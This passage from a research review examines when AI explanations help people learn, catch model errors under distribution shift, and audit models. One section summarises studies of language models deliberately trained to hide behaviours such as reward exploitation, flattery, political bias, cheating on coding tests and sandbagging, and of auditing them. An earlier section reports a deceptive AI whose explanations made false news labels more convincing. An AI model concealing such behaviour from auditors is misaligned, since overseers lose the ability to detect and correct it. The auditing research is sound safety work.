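Now suppose the doctor sees many patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for everyone after. With tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never gets the chance to learn about test 1. After two patients, the cautious choice is still ahead, with a total error of 0.1825 against 0.2525. After three, its total is 0.2725 and teaching has won. If the hospital weights each patient's error by a discount factor δ relative to the patient before, teaching is better over an endless series of patients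 when

0.2525 < 0.0925 + 0.09 δ / (1 − δ)

which means δ > 0.64.

Noti and colleagues prove that an algorithm in this setting can always do best by recommending one fixed set of tests for every patient. Each test contributes separately to the error, so if teaching the doctor about a test is worthwhile at all, the algorithm should start with the first patient. The more the designer cares about the future, or the faster the doctor learns, the more informative the best set becomes.

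This result depends on the tests being independent. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) let the results correlate, as medical results usually do. In their model, the doctor estimates a missing result from the results on the screen and then applies a personal weight to the estimate. A doctor who has only ever seen chest X-rays and blood cultures will still estimate a patient's oxygen level, and will keep giving it the wrong weight. They prove that showing a fixed set of tests can then do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy as future decisions matter more. The best policy varies the tests at first, so that the doctor learns about each of them, and then settles on one set.

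Even a small correlation can make alternating between tests better than repeating one. In their simplest case, the algorithm can show one of two equally important tests, and the doctor starts by giving both a weight of zero. If showing a test halves the doctor's error about its weight, and the discount factor is 0.99, alternating is better once the correlation exceeds about 0.12. With a discount factor of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.76.

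In both models, the algorithm chooses which features the doctor sees, and the doctor learns from experience with them. Neither model includes explanations, and their main results assume that the algorithm knows the true weights, the doctor's weights and how fast the doctor learns. Still, the trade-off should apply to an explanation that directs attention to some features over others. Noti and colleagues mention that many weather apps display humidity, which people know how to read, although the dew point better captures how uncomfortable humid air feels. An experiment that scored each display on a single forecast would favor humidity. Scoring explanations one decision at a time could similarly favor those that tell people what they already understand.

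### Skill that leaves with the AI

The officer and the doctor in these models learn correctly from everything they see. Real people may stop studying the case once an answer is available. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized trials with 1,222 participants in total. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to each problem and would give it to anyone who asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

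In the first trial, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. Part of that gap may come from the exclusion rule. It dropped people who solved too few early problems, so weak participants could stay in if they had the assistant's help. In the second trial, everyone was screened with a pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, people who had used the assistant scored 76%, against 89% for those who had worked alone. People who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems in all three trials, though the difference in the second was small enough to be due to chance.

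How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second trial, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Its 124 participants put six objects in order before, during and after a period in which some of them could pay to have the AI reveal an object's position. Between the first phase and the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. This is weak evidence that access itself did harm, because the difference between no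 help and cheap help was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, and the cheap-help group was only slower. Effort was more clearly associated with improvement. People who spent more of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made little difference after adjusting for effort and initial ability.

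The AI in these experiments gave people solutions or parts of solutions, so the results concern answers more than explanations. They still suggest a difficulty for explanations, because a prediction is also an answer, and people can take it and ignore the explanation that comes with it.

### When explanations teach

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) was among the first studies to test this directly. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fiber. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up first in a pretest, then in a question with some form of help, and finally in a test without help. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first question and the third.

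In the first experiment, a simulated AI recommended a meal and explained why. People chose better while they had this help, but their learning score afterwards was 0.21, close to the 0.19 they scored on facts where they had only been told whether their answer was right. When the same explanation came after they had answered, along with the correct answer, they scored 0.33. In the second experiment, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation, and again learned no more than they did without that help. In the third, the AI gave only the explanation, so people had to work out for themselves which meal it favored. They scored 0.34, compared with 0.14 with no help, and a replication gave similar results.

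An ideal learner would lose nothing by also seeing the recommendation, because it could ignore it. The participants apparently learned less when they saw it, a behavioral effect that no calculation of information gain would predict. This evidence is limited because it comes from comparing separate experiments, not from randomly assigning people to see an explanation with or without a recommendation. The screen for the explanation-only version also drew more attention to the explanation. The AI was always right, and the final test came within the same session of a few minutes. Finally, the sentence about avocados states a fact about food, whereas a feature attribution shows only how a model weighed its inputs, so people would have to infer the fact themselves.

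Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) report in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that the content of an explanation matters too. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. They did five cases alone, then 14 with either one of four kinds of AI support or none, then five more alone. The AI was right on about 71% of the cases. An ordinary ("unilateral") explanation listed everything in favor of the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation compared that choice with the one most people were predicted to make. The predictions came from a model trained on other people's answers. For a retired woman who wants both strength and flexibility, the contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates is better because it does more for flexibility.

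| Support during the 14 cases | Later unaided accuracy, adjusted for the pretest |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 0.43 |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 0.47 |

The predicted contrast beat the unilateral explanation by 0.08, or about two-fifths of a question on a five-question test, and the difference was statistically significant. Both groups saw recommendations from the same AI, so this is good evidence that one way of explaining can teach more than another. However, the contrastive screen gave people extra information by showing them a popular wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and added background knowledge that the predictive model did not contain, such as which exercises build flexibility.

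The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether explaining teaches more than recommending alone, because no group saw a recommendation without an explanation. The unilateral group's advantage over people without AI was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and any advantage could have come from the recommendations. The exclusion rules may also have inflated the AI groups' results, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% from those groups but, by their description, not from the group without AI.

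### Novices reading lung scans

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more realistic evidence from two trials at a teaching hospital in China, with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans for lung cancer. After an hour's lecture, the trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then classified 30 new scans as benign or malignant. In workshops with AI, each scan came with an outline around the suspicious nodule, an estimated probability of cancer and seven measured features, such as the nodule's volume and composition. The AI classified 25 of the 30 test scans correctly.

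The first trial divided 336 trainees into four equal groups, which had the AI only in the workshop, only during the test, in both or in neither. Trainees who never had the AI classified 67.8% of the scans correctly. Those who had it only in the workshop classified 71.0% correctly without its help, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. Accuracy was 75.5% for those who had it only during the test and 81.3% for those who had it in both.

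In the second trial, with another 240 trainees, He and colleagues compared accuracy only on the last 15 scans, which everyone read unaided. Trainees who had used the full AI on the first 15 scans got 87.7% of the rest right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had it. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with fractions. He and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether people can copy the output without looking at the task. Their trainees had the scan in front of them, had to make the diagnosis themselves and could win a prize for accuracy. That explanation is plausible, but neither team varied these conditions.

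A third group in the second trial comes closest to testing explanations. In their workshop, the AI displayed the outline and the probability of cancer without the other measured features. These trainees later got 82.4% right, a gain of 0.047 over trainees without AI. He and colleagues describe this effect as smaller than that of the full workshop in the first trial, and infer that removing the explanations may have weakened the lesson. Most of their figures point the other way:

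| Change relative to trainees without AI | Full workshop, first trial | Reduced workshop, second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.032 | +0.047 |
| Precision (share of cancer diagnoses that were right) | +0.047 | +0.036 |
| Recall (share of cancers found) | −0.041 | +0.046 |
| Confidence-weighted score per scan | +0.68 | +0.86 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | +0.034 | −0.003 |

Only precision and the match between confidence and accuracy improved less with the reduced workshop. The reduced workshop also looks less effective on confidence-weighted scores, with 12.8 points against 20.5, but the paper reports these scores as totals, and the reduced workshop's total covers only 15 scans rather than 30.

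The trials don't establish whether the measured features helped learning, hurt it or made no difference. The two workshops were in separate trials, with different trainees and test scans, and the groups without AI scored 67.8% in one and 77.8% in the other. The two accuracy gains differ by 0.015, with a standard error of about 0.021, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trials do show that novices can learn from a model's output with most of the explanation removed, much as the loan officer learns from predictions. But the reduced workshop still included the outline, which showed trainees where to look, so it doesn't show what they would have learned from the probabilities alone.

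The value of what the trainees learned also depends on the payoff. The first trial used 15 malignant and 15 benign scans, so the workshop's effects on accuracy and recall amount to about 1.6 fewer false alarms and 0.6 more missed cancers per trainee. The change in missed cancers was not statistically significant, but taken at face value it would make the full workshop harmful wherever a missed cancer is more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

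People who learn from the same model may also make the same mistakes. He and colleagues calculated how well committees of three trainees would do by majority vote. After the full workshop, committees would have been right 73.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% if their members' errors had been independent. That shortfall of 6.4 percentage points was larger than the 5.1 points for trainees without AI, so the committees kept slightly less of the benefit than their members did individually. Using the AI on the first 15 scans had the opposite effect, reducing the shortfall from 5.2 to 2.6 points. This difference would matter to a hospital that relies on second opinions, but a payoff for one person's decision does not measure it.

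### Learning the wrong rule

An explanation can be accurate about a model and still mislead people about the world. Counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have been approved with a higher income," are especially prone to this because people ordinarily use such sentences to talk about causes. But a model may rely on income only because it correlates with something else. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) reports an experiment in which counterfactual explanations of an AI's predictions unjustifiably shifted lay people's beliefs about what the features cause. Someone who learned about lending this way might predict repayment well enough, yet give applicants bad advice on how to become better borrowers.

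Explanations can also make false answers more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) compared people who saw a deceptive AI label news headlines as true or false with people who also saw its explanations. In the paper's regression, the false labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72. Unlike the learning experiments, this comparison included a group that saw the AI's verdict without the explanation, so it shows that explanations have an effect of their own. But it measured belief in the headlines that the AI had labeled, not whether people carried a false rule over to new ones.

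### Isolating what the explanation teaches

To measure how much explanations contribute to learning, a trial would need at least three groups working through the same cases. One would see only the cases, one would also see the model's predictions, and one would see the predictions with explanations. All groups would get the same feedback about outcomes, or none. The researchers would then remove the AI and test everyone on new cases some weeks later. Comparing the third group with the second would show how much the explanations added, and comparing the second with the first would show how much the predictions added. A fourth group with explanations but no predictions would let the researchers test Gajos and Mamykina's result within a single experiment.

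The group that sees only the cases matters because people can learn from practice alone. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in a simulation in which language models tutored another model. The simulated student did not reliably do better on new problems after tutoring than after simply attempting a related problem. Simulated students may not learn as people do, but a trial with people needs the same comparison.

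The delay matters because all the experiments with people described here tested them soon after the help ended. Liu and colleagues cannot say whether the losses they found last for hours or days, and Buçinca and colleagues say the same about their gains. The new cases should include some in which familiar cues conflict, because people who have learned different rules will agree on the easy cases. They should also include some that the model would get wrong, to show whether people have learned its mistakes.

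Before recruiting participants, the researchers could calculate how much an ideal learner would gain from the explanations after seeing the same cases and predictions. This would apply Hullman and colleagues' check on the room for improvement to learning as well as to decisions. For the lender with two marks, the gain after five applications is 0.004, so a trial on that task could hardly find that explanations give officers new information, however good the explanations were.

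The trial would also have to be large. Suppose explanations produced half of the 0.032 gain from the full workshop in the first lung-cancer trial, and scores varied as much as they did there. Researchers would then need roughly 370 trainees in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that half at the usual 5% significance level, whereas He and colleagues had 84.

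## Spotting model errors when conditions change

A model that did well in testing can start to fail once people rely on it, because the conditions of use no longer match those of the test. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes three common causes of this distribution shift. A hospital may install new record-keeping software that formats the same information differently. Its population may change, as when wealthier people move into a poorer district and bring different patterns of disease. Patients' behavior may also change, with many more asking about a rare condition after a celebrity announces being diagnosed with it.

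An explanation might show that a model depends on something likely to stop working, which would let someone replace the model before it does much harm.

### Two models with the same test score

Suppose that in the lender's test data the income and postcode marks always agree, and each matches repayment 85% of the time. A model that follows income and a model that follows postcode would make identical predictions on this data, and both would score 0.85. The lender has one of the two and considers each equally likely. A feature attribution could show which one it has, because methods such as SHAP also run the model on invented applicants whose marks conflict.

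Now suppose new housing may have made the postcode mark uninformative. If so, the postcode model is right only 50% of the time, while the income model is still right 85% of the time. Before the next applications arrive, the lender must either keep its model or switch to manual review, which is right 70% of the time. The lender assigns probability q to the change having happened.

On the test data, where q is zero, the lender should keep whichever model it has, so a benchmark computed from those data gives no value to knowing which one that is. For other values of q, a lender without an explanation expects 0.85 − 0.175q from keeping its model, because there is an even chance that it has the postcode model, which yields 0.85 − 0.35q on average. A lender with a perfect explanation should replace the postcode model when q exceeds 3/7, because keeping it would then yield less than the 0.70 expected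 from replacing it. Since that lender would still keep the income model, it expects an average of (0.85 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.775.

| Chance of a change, q | Best payoff without the explanation | Best payoff with a perfect explanation | Value of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3/7 | 0.85 − 0.175q (keep) | 0.85 − 0.175q (keep either model) | 0 |
| 3/7 to 6/7 | 0.85 − 0.175q (keep) | 0.775 (replace only the postcode model) | 0.175q − 0.075 |
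| 6/7 or more | 0.70 (review) | 0.775 (replace only the postcode model) | 0.075 |

The value of q at which the explanation starts to matter depends on the accuracy of the fallback. If manual review were right 80% of the time, the lender would have reason to replace the postcode model once q passed 1/7.

Real explanations can also be wrong. Suppose the change is certain and the attribution points to the right mark with probability r. When it points to income, keeping the model earns 0.85r + 0.50(1 − r), or 0.50 + 0.35r, which beats manual review only if r is above 4/7. Since the attribution points to income half the time, its value is 0.175r − 0.10 above that threshold and zero below it. An attribution that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.04, about half as much as a perfect one.

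An explanation's value for this purpose therefore depends on how likely conditions are to change and how accurate the explanation is, and experiments on a fixed set of test cases measure neither. To calculate that value, someone must also have thought of the change and given it a probability, which is hard for changes that nobody can list in advance.

Hullman and colleagues include debugging in their framework. The developer chooses a repaired model, and the payoff is that model's accuracy on a test dataset. If the test data come from before the change, the lender's two models score the same, so by this measure there is nothing to repair. Finding the weak model earns credit under the framework only if the evaluator includes the change in the decision problem.

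### Users who check one case at a time

The lender in the example is deciding whether to use a model at all. Most users have to decide whether to follow a model's prediction in a single case. An explanation could help them reject a bad prediction by showing that it rests on something irrelevant.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw the diagnosis with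 little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses give little support for this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who had read its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. For those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation, the figure was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses did worst, accepting a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time, although doctors use such lists partly to avoid settling on one answer too early. All these rates come from only a few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 when it reasoned step by step and on five when it gave its standard answer.

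Part of the improvement may be due to better advice, since GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, but this also removed the cases on which AI advice had made the most difference. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still had an advantage (p = 0.016). If that advantage is real, radiologists probably accepted correct diagnoses more readily or found the right answer more often after rejecting a wrong one.

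Some errors are easier to catch than others. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reported illegal online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act with help from an AI that gave one of two styles of explanation. The AI's mistakes reduced their accuracy under both styles. Near misses reduced it most, and out-of-scope advice reduced it least. This is a problem under distribution shift, because a model that has relied on a shortcut will often make plausible mistakes, such as refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode.

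Explanations can also make people reject correct predictions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied models that first detect features a person can name, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then use them to make a prediction. Its bird-identification experiment suggests that wrongly detected features led users to reject correct predictions, and that letting users correct the features may have reduced the problem. The evidence is weak (p = 0.042), and no case had more than two wrong features. Still, a user who looks for errors in explanations will find some that do not affect the prediction.

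Other users hardly look at explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) began as a study of how the design of explanations affects trust. The researchers found from their data that participants did not read all the explanations in detail, as they had wrongly assumed they would, so they studied what makes people engage with explanations at all.

A benefit from explanations does not prove that people used their content. Hullman and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model's predictions raised accuracy by 0.10, but highlighting random words raised it by 0.07, and the confidence intervals overlap. People who do nearly as well with random highlights are unlikely to notice when a highlight based on the model falls on the wrong word.

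Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether users notice a systematic fault. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, they gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Each clinician was asked to judge two cases alone, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations of the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

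| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about a fifth of the loss from the biased model, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. But if explanations had worked by exposing faults, they should have helped much more with the biased model than with the standard one. The estimated benefits were similar, at 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5 with the standard one.

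If these figures are accurate, AI without explanations would do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 20% of its predictions were biased in this way. With explanations, the limit would be about 33%. Explanations might therefore make a partly faulty model less harmful on average, even if few clinicians could say what was wrong with it.

Researchers had studied how people use AI in unfamiliar conditions before this trial. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), Liu, Lai and Tan noted that most experiments split a single dataset at random into training and test cases, which is a best case for the AI. They ran experiments on three tasks, using both familiar cases and cases unlike the training data, and found clear differences between the two. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful, but improved performance only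 to a limited extent and may have reinforced people's biases. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin also studied how people rely on models when the mix of cases changes. Hatherley cites experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, also from 2021, as evidence that explanations can overload people with information and so make them overconfident in a model.

Even in ordinary conditions, an explanation may add little once the user has the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also had heat maps showing which regions influenced those predictions. The additional increase with heat maps was not significant.

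### Developers looking for a flaw they cannot name

Developers are better placed than users to spot these errors, because they can inspect a model on many cases before anyone depends on it. In one notable success, Ribeiro and colleagues used the explanation method LIME to show that an image classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. Such a cue is spurious, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. Medical models pick up spurious cues too, and one model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. But developers seldom know in advance which cue to look for.

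Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added an artificial cue (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class of image. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class. They then compared explanations of the defective models with those of sound ones.

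When the tag was in the image, heat maps of the defective model highlighted it. But they often highlighted the tag for sound models as well, so a developer might try to repair a model that had no defect. The methods were poor at revealing reliance on blur. When the images being explained did not contain the tag or the stripes, the explanations gave no clear sign that the model was defective, so a developer would already need to have picked out images that contained them.

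The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

| Information shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, with warning |
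|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rated the defective model unfavorably. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the cue is unknown. The medians allow a slightly more favorable reading. Without any warning, the heat maps and concept scores lowered the rating of the defective model by a point and did not change the rating of the sound model, so they conveyed some information. But the defective model's rating fell only to 3, the middle of the scale. An explanation that raises a doubt too weak to change the decision has no value for that decision, just like an attribution that is right less than four times in seven.

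*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It notes that the field has no agreed way to compare types of explanation, and proposes a measure that researchers can apply to all of them. The disagreement may therefore be partly about measurement. A method that scores well would still have to make the flaw clear to a person, which the deployment ratings suggest is a separate difficulty.

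Developers who do suspect a particular cue can more simply add it to some images and see whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish that their own models were defective. The explanations they tested worked best for visible cues that the user already knew about, but in those cases developers can run the direct test, which is easier to interpret.

### Auditing language models for hidden behavior

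Auditors of large language models have to search more widely because the possible faults are hard to list. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. Three of the teams found the hidden objective, although they did not know at the start what they were looking for. Such audits can therefore succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to establish which tools were responsible.

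Bricken and colleagues (2025) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human auditors with AI agents, which examined the same model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 56 language models that they built. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Some tools exposed the model's internal workings. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Others only varied the prompts or the way the model generated text.

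With chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second AI to generate many varied prompts, without using the model's internals, and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The benefit of tools that did use the internals depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. For models that learned their behavior from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training against confession, these tools reduced success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity toward honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because the models often confessed to faults they did not have.

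Internal tools did help the agent find some behaviors it would otherwise have missed. In one set of models trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with sparse autoencoders. It succeeded in 15 with a method that generated many opening phrases for the model's answers. In another case, the model cheated on coding tests, and the autoencoder picked out a relevant clue, features about the format of programming problems. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. In the benchmark's terms, this was behavioral loss, because the tool supplied useful information that the agent failed to use.

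Haiku is a small model, so a stronger agent might make better use of this evidence. The hidden behaviors were also artificial, and may be easier to detect than faults that arise in ordinary training. Prompts are not always enough, either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

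Hullman and colleagues tried to measure how much an explanation adds to an audit. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then randomly assigned one of the two to each test text. The auditor saw the text and the model's continuation, and scored 1 for correctly judging whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation was a list of one to five sparse-autoencoder features with plain-language descriptions.

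For an ideal auditor, the value of the explanation rose up to three features and then leveled off. The decisions that Hullman and colleagues call human came from another language model, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. Hullman and colleagues infer that the simulated auditor left much of the available information unused.

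The demonstration shows how to calculate the value of an audit tool, but it is weak evidence about auditors. Qwen both wrote the feature descriptions and made the judgments. Only the prompt with features cast Qwen as a security analyst, so the features were not the only difference between the prompts. Each judgment concerned a single text, whereas a real auditor would see many outputs from the same model and could combine small clues. Finally, a correct verdict earns the same score whatever its consequences. For the lender, identifying the postcode model had no value until a change became likely enough to act on.

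### When the model itself changes

Developers often respond to distribution shift by retraining the model on newer data, which creates a different problem for its users. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details and accepts the system's diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters identical details for another patient and gets a different diagnosis. Two hospitals could also get different diagnoses from identical details on the same day if they had updated their copies of the system separately. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, since new training data can make a model less accurate overall or for some groups.

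Users learn over time when they can rely on a model, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model until they learned how the new version behaved. Hatherley calls the underlying problem "update opacity", meaning that even experts cannot say why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

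Hatherley argues that ordinary explanations cannot reduce update opacity, because each describes only the current version of the model. This seems slightly too strong, since a lender that had saved an attribution from before the update could compare it with a new one and see, for example, that importance had shifted from postcode to income. But the comparison would be hard to interpret, because models that perform equally well can have quite different attributions, so a change in attributions need not mean a change in reliability.

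One alternative Hatherley considers is an explanation designed to state why the old version gave one answer and the new version another. Researchers have done little work on such explanations, which could be as approximate as other kinds. In promising related work on language models, Sheshadri and colleagues report that an AI agent that compared a model's internal activity before and after additional training could infer the subject of that training more accurately than methods that relied on prompts. Developers could also publish an "update card" that lists changes in a model's accuracy, training data and known biases, though this would be impractical for a system that changes every other day and might not help with a particular case.

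Another option is to choose updates that disturb users less. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Like the single-decision benchmark, this score can't distinguish between models that agree on all the data used to compute it. If the lender replaces the postcode model with the income model, the score on the old data is 1, because the two models agree on every applicant. Once the postcode mark has become noise, the score is 0.85. The officers would then see new errors on 15% of the applications that the old model would have got right, even though testing on the old data had shown none.

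### Monitoring, testing and uncertainty estimates

An attribution can show the lender which mark its model follows, but not whether the postcode mark has stopped working. A drift monitor, which compares incoming cases with the training data, supplies the second kind of information without the first. If a perfect monitor showed that the change had happened, a lender who did not know which model it had would switch to manual review, because keeping the model would earn only 0.675 on average. The gains over having neither tool are:

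| Chance of a change | Perfect explanation alone | Perfect monitor alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |
| 90% | 0.0750 | 0.0150 | 0.0825 |

When a change is no more likely than not, an explanation and a monitor are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If the chance of a change is 10%, the explanation alone gives the lender no reason to replace the postcode model. If the lender also has a monitor, it can keep that model until the alarm sounds and then drop it. A lender with the income model can ignore the alarm. An explanation that looks worthless by itself may therefore be useful to an organization that already monitors its data.

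Testing on shifted data is a closer substitute for explanations. The lender could invent a file with a good income mark and a bad postcode mark, run the model on it, and learn immediately which mark the model follows, but it would have to think of testing the postcode first. Checking the model against recent outcomes doesn't require that foresight. Suppose the change is certain and the lender checks its model against ten new applicants whose outcomes it knows, keeping the model if at least eight predictions were right. This check is worth 0.056, about as much as an attribution that points to the right mark 89% of the time. But loans take years to default, while an explanation is available on the first day, so explanations have the greatest advantage where outcomes take longest to observe.

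A model's ordinary confidence is a poor guide after a change, because it reflects the old data. The lender's postcode model would still report 85% confidence but be right only half the time. A score for how unusual each case is can do better. The two marks always agreed in the lender's old data, but after the change they conflict in half of all files. If a detector flags those files and the lender sends them to manual review, the model is right on 85% of the rest, whichever mark it follows. The lender's average payoff is then (0.85 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.775, the same as with a perfect explanation, and the lender doesn't need to find out which model it has. If no change has happened, the detector flags no files and the lender's payoff is unaffected.

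Some evidence suggests that people can use such a score. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, converted a measure of how far a case lies from the training data into a confidence score. Participants in their user study relied on results with high scores and disregarded those with low ones. A confidence score is closer to what users need than a heat map, because they don't have to judge the model's reasons themselves.

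Uncertainty estimates can also go out of date. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combines the judgments of a person and an AI into a short list of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. When the person's strategy or the noise in the data changed, a fixed version of the method drifted from that rate and did not recover, while a version that kept updating stayed close to it. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found a limit to updating in systems that choose which AI answers to send for human review as the questions move from one subject to another. Adjusting the review threshold could not make up for a score that ranked the answers no better than chance.

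Monitoring the model alone may also miss a change in how well people and the model complement each other. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the relationship between human and AI forecasts can vary across topics in ways that are difficult to anticipate. It tracked this relationship by dividing the covariance between human and AI judgments by the variance of the AI's judgments. Large shifts in this ratio sometimes coincided with differences in how well a method for combining the forecasts carried over to a new topic. Because the ratio doesn't require outcomes, an organization could compute it years before the first loan defaulted, but a shift would be a weak basis for an alarm because the two coincided only sometimes.

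None of these studies compares such tools with explanations on the same shift. A trial could do so by letting people use a sound model until they relied on it, then changing the data without notice. Some participants would have explanations, some a drift alarm, some both and some neither. The researchers would record how many cases passed after the change before people stopped relying on the model, and how often people in a control group with unchanged data stopped relying on it. Without the control group, an explanation that makes people suspicious of every model would look like a success.

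## Contesting a decision

In the lending officer's decision problem, the applicant supplies a file and, if given the loan, later repays or defaults, but has nothing to decide. Once the lender refuses the loan, the applicant can choose to contest the refusal or accept it. The payoff of this choice also differs from the officer's. The applicant gains if the lender reverses its decision, but a challenge takes time and paperwork and may involve fees.

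The two people also start with different information. The officer has the recorded file but may not know whether it is accurate, while the applicant knows their own income but not the figure the lender has on record. A copy of the file would give the officer no new information, but it may be the most useful thing the lender could give the applicant.

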